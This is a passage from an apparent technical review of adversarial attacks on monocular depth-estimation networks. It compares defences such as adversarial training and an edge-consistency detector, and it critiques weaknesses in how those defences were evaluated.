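| Training | Clean RMSE | PGD, 13 | PGD, 26 | PGD, 51 | Auto-PGD, 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 4.63 | 4.74 | 11.68 | 17.10 | 10.22 |
| Rebuilding, few pixels changed | 4.82 | 0.82 | 1.53 | 3.46 | 0.93 |
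| Rebuilding, all pixels changed | 4.82 | 0.67 | 1.38 | 3.81 | Not given |
| Depth labels, few pixels changed | 4.65 | 1.29 | 2.53 | 6.14 | 3.28 |
| Contrastive, few pixels changed | 6.37 | 6.61 | 12.74 | 20.14 | 4.58 |

Cheng and colleagues write that attacks at a tenth of the pixel range caused more than 10 metres of error on the original network but less than 1 metre on their hardened models. The error stayed below 1 metre for only one hardened version, the one trained by rebuilding with few pixels changed, and only under Auto-PGD. Plain PGD with the same perturbation limit caused 1.53 metres of error on that version. The improvement is still large, and RMSE on clean images rose by only 4 per cent.

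The protection depended partly on the attack used in training. When an attacker could freely change a third of the car's pixels, the network trained on few-pixel attacks was wrong by 0.52 metres and the one trained on all-pixel attacks by 4.32 metres. The protection was also weaker on objects not used in training. With a tenth of the pixels changed, the error was 0.25 metres on the training car and between 0.65 and 1.62 metres on three other cars and a traffic barrier. The original network's errors on those four objects were between 4.3 and 6.4 metres.

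These attacks were white-box and computed separately for each network, but they changed only the pasted object. Wong and colleagues had shown that pixels outside an object can alter its predicted depth, so an attack on the whole image might be stronger. In a longer 2024 version of the study, Cheng and colleagues also allowed for differences in lighting between the car and the street, and the main results stayed the same.

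### Looking for edges that disagree

A detector flags suspected attacks without changing the prediction. Klingner, Ravi Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception*, built one for a network that predicts both depth and segmentation. It checks whether outlines agree across the image, the depth map and the segmentation. In a clean street picture, a car's outline usually appears in all three, but an attack tends to break this agreement. Training for several tasks may itself give depth some protection, but the detector doesn't depend on that.

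The detector extracts edges from all three and scores each pair by structural similarity, which is computed over small patches. It raises an alarm if at least two of the three scores fall below thresholds set on clean images. Klingner and colleagues also trained the network to make its edges agree more closely, which left its accuracy on clean images almost unchanged.

The detector's main drawback is false alarms. Its thresholds were set to flag 5 per cent of clean images, which at the system's speed of 20 frames per second means an average of one false alarm every second.

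The table gives the percentage of KITTI images flagged at each budget. Klingner and colleagues define the budget as the typical change per pixel value, not the largest.

| Attack | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 12 | 49 | 96 | 100 |
| FGSM on segmentation | 11 | 42 | 97 | 100 |
| PGD on depth | 5 | 16 | 64 | 100 |
| PGD on both tasks | 6 | 26 | 74 | 98 |
| PGD on both tasks and the detector | 8 | 28 | 77 | 96 |

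The paper concludes that the detector reliably catches all perturbations from a budget of 8 upward, but on KITTI it missed about a third of the PGD attacks on depth at that budget. At a budget of 2, it flagged PGD attacks on depth no more often than clean images. It did better on Cityscapes, where it flagged 75 per cent of depth attacks at a budget of 4 and all of them at 8. The detector also flagged plain noise at a budget of 8 more often than PGD attacks, so it probably reacts to roughness in the picture as well as to damage in the depth map.

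The last row gives the results for an attacker who knows the detector. This attack tries to keep the edges consistent while raising the depth and segmentation losses. The detection rate hardly changed, and Klingner and colleagues conclude that even an attacker with white-box knowledge cannot fool the detector. They suggest that damaging the outputs conflicts with keeping the edges consistent.

For some attacks, fooling the depth model doesn't conflict with evading the detector. The detector divides inverse depth by its average over the image before extracting edges. If an attack makes the whole scene appear 10 per cent farther away, every inverse depth and the average shrink by the same factor, so the depth edges don't change. If the segmentation also stays the same, only the faint perturbation in the image could trigger the detector. Wong and colleagues achieved such rescaling with a budget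 of 5 or less, but Klingner and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks.

### Four ways a defence test misleads

The table applies three checks to these studies. The fourth, for hidden gradients, depends on patterns in the results.

| Defence | Attack computed against the defence? | Steps | Budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, 2020 | No | 500 | Four, 0.5 to 5.1 |
| Training on rescaling attacks | Not stated | 500 | Four, 0.5 to 5.1 |
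| Diffusion denoising | Yes | 50 | One, 3 |
| Dithering, then blur | For the dithering only | 50 | One, 3 |
| Averaging over shifts | For classification only | 10 | One for depth, 8 |
| Training by rebuilding a view | Yes | 10 | Three, 13 to 51 |
| Edge detector | Through a substitute loss | Standard settings | Six, 1 to 32 |

A perturbation computed before a defence was added tests only whether the old attack still works on the defended system. With low-noise denoising, reusing the old perturbation instead of computing a new one made the difference between 1.4 and 6.1 metres. The 2020 blur test has this weakness, as do most of the tests of filters against scratched lenses. Wong and colleagues' test of adversarial training may have it too, because they do not say whether they computed new perturbations for the retrained network. If they reused the old ones, a new attack would probably get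 closer to its target.

Some defences were tested with too few attack steps. Mao and colleagues' attacks on depth did far more damage after 100 steps than after 10, so the 10-step results for shift-averaging and for training by rebuilding could change considerably with more steps. The attack on shift-averaging was also mild, raising the base network's RMSE by only 0.25 metres. Shift-averaging recovered a third of that increase, which is weak evidence that it would help against a stronger attack. The joint attack on Hu and Okatani's mask took a single step, so the mask probably protects even less than they reported.

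**Hidden gradients.** Gradient masking made some of Ghamizi and colleagues' multi-task networks look robust to PGD. One warning sign of masking is that a stronger attack does less damage than a weaker one. An informed attacker can always ignore what they know, so a well-built informed attack should never do worse than an uninformed one. Against dithering followed by blur, however, the informed attack caused an error of 0.79 metres and the uninformed one 0.80. In the same study, when the attack included rounding at every step, even an undefended classifier's accuracy rose from 0.4 to 92 per cent, evidently because the shortcut gradient guided the attack poorly.

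The test of the edge detector has a similar problem. Its segmentation edges come from hard labels, which have no gradient, so the attacker used a smooth substitute. Raising the substitute's weight from 0.01 to 1 barely changed detection. That could mean the detector is hard to fool, or that the substitute gave the attacker no useful gradient. It would help to drop the other two losses and check whether the attack can improve edge agreement at all.

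Cheng and colleagues' results contain two milder signs. Auto-PGD usually finds stronger perturbations than plain PGD, but it did less damage to their best-known version (0.93 metres, compared with 1.53 for plain PGD). In the few-pixel tests, a perturbation computed on a different hardened network moved the same version's depth estimates by 0.29 metres, while a direct attack moved them by 0.25. The 4-centimetre gap may be chance, but direct attacks are normally much stronger than transferred ones.

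Testing at one budget may not show which of two defences is better, because their ranking can change with the budget. In Wong and colleagues' tests on Monodepth2, blur and adversarial training protected the model about equally at the smallest budget, but adversarial training protected it better at larger ones. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, training on all-pixel attacks gave the lower error at budgets of 13 and 26 but the higher error at 51. The diffusion and dithering results all come from a budget of 3, so they don't show how quickly either defence fails as perturbations grow.

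Testing with a very large budget also checks the attack itself. With a budget of 128, an attacker can turn any picture into uniform grey, which contains no information about depth. If the measured error at that budget is still low, the attack is broken and its results at smaller budgets mean little. The largest budget in the table is 51, so the table does not include this check.
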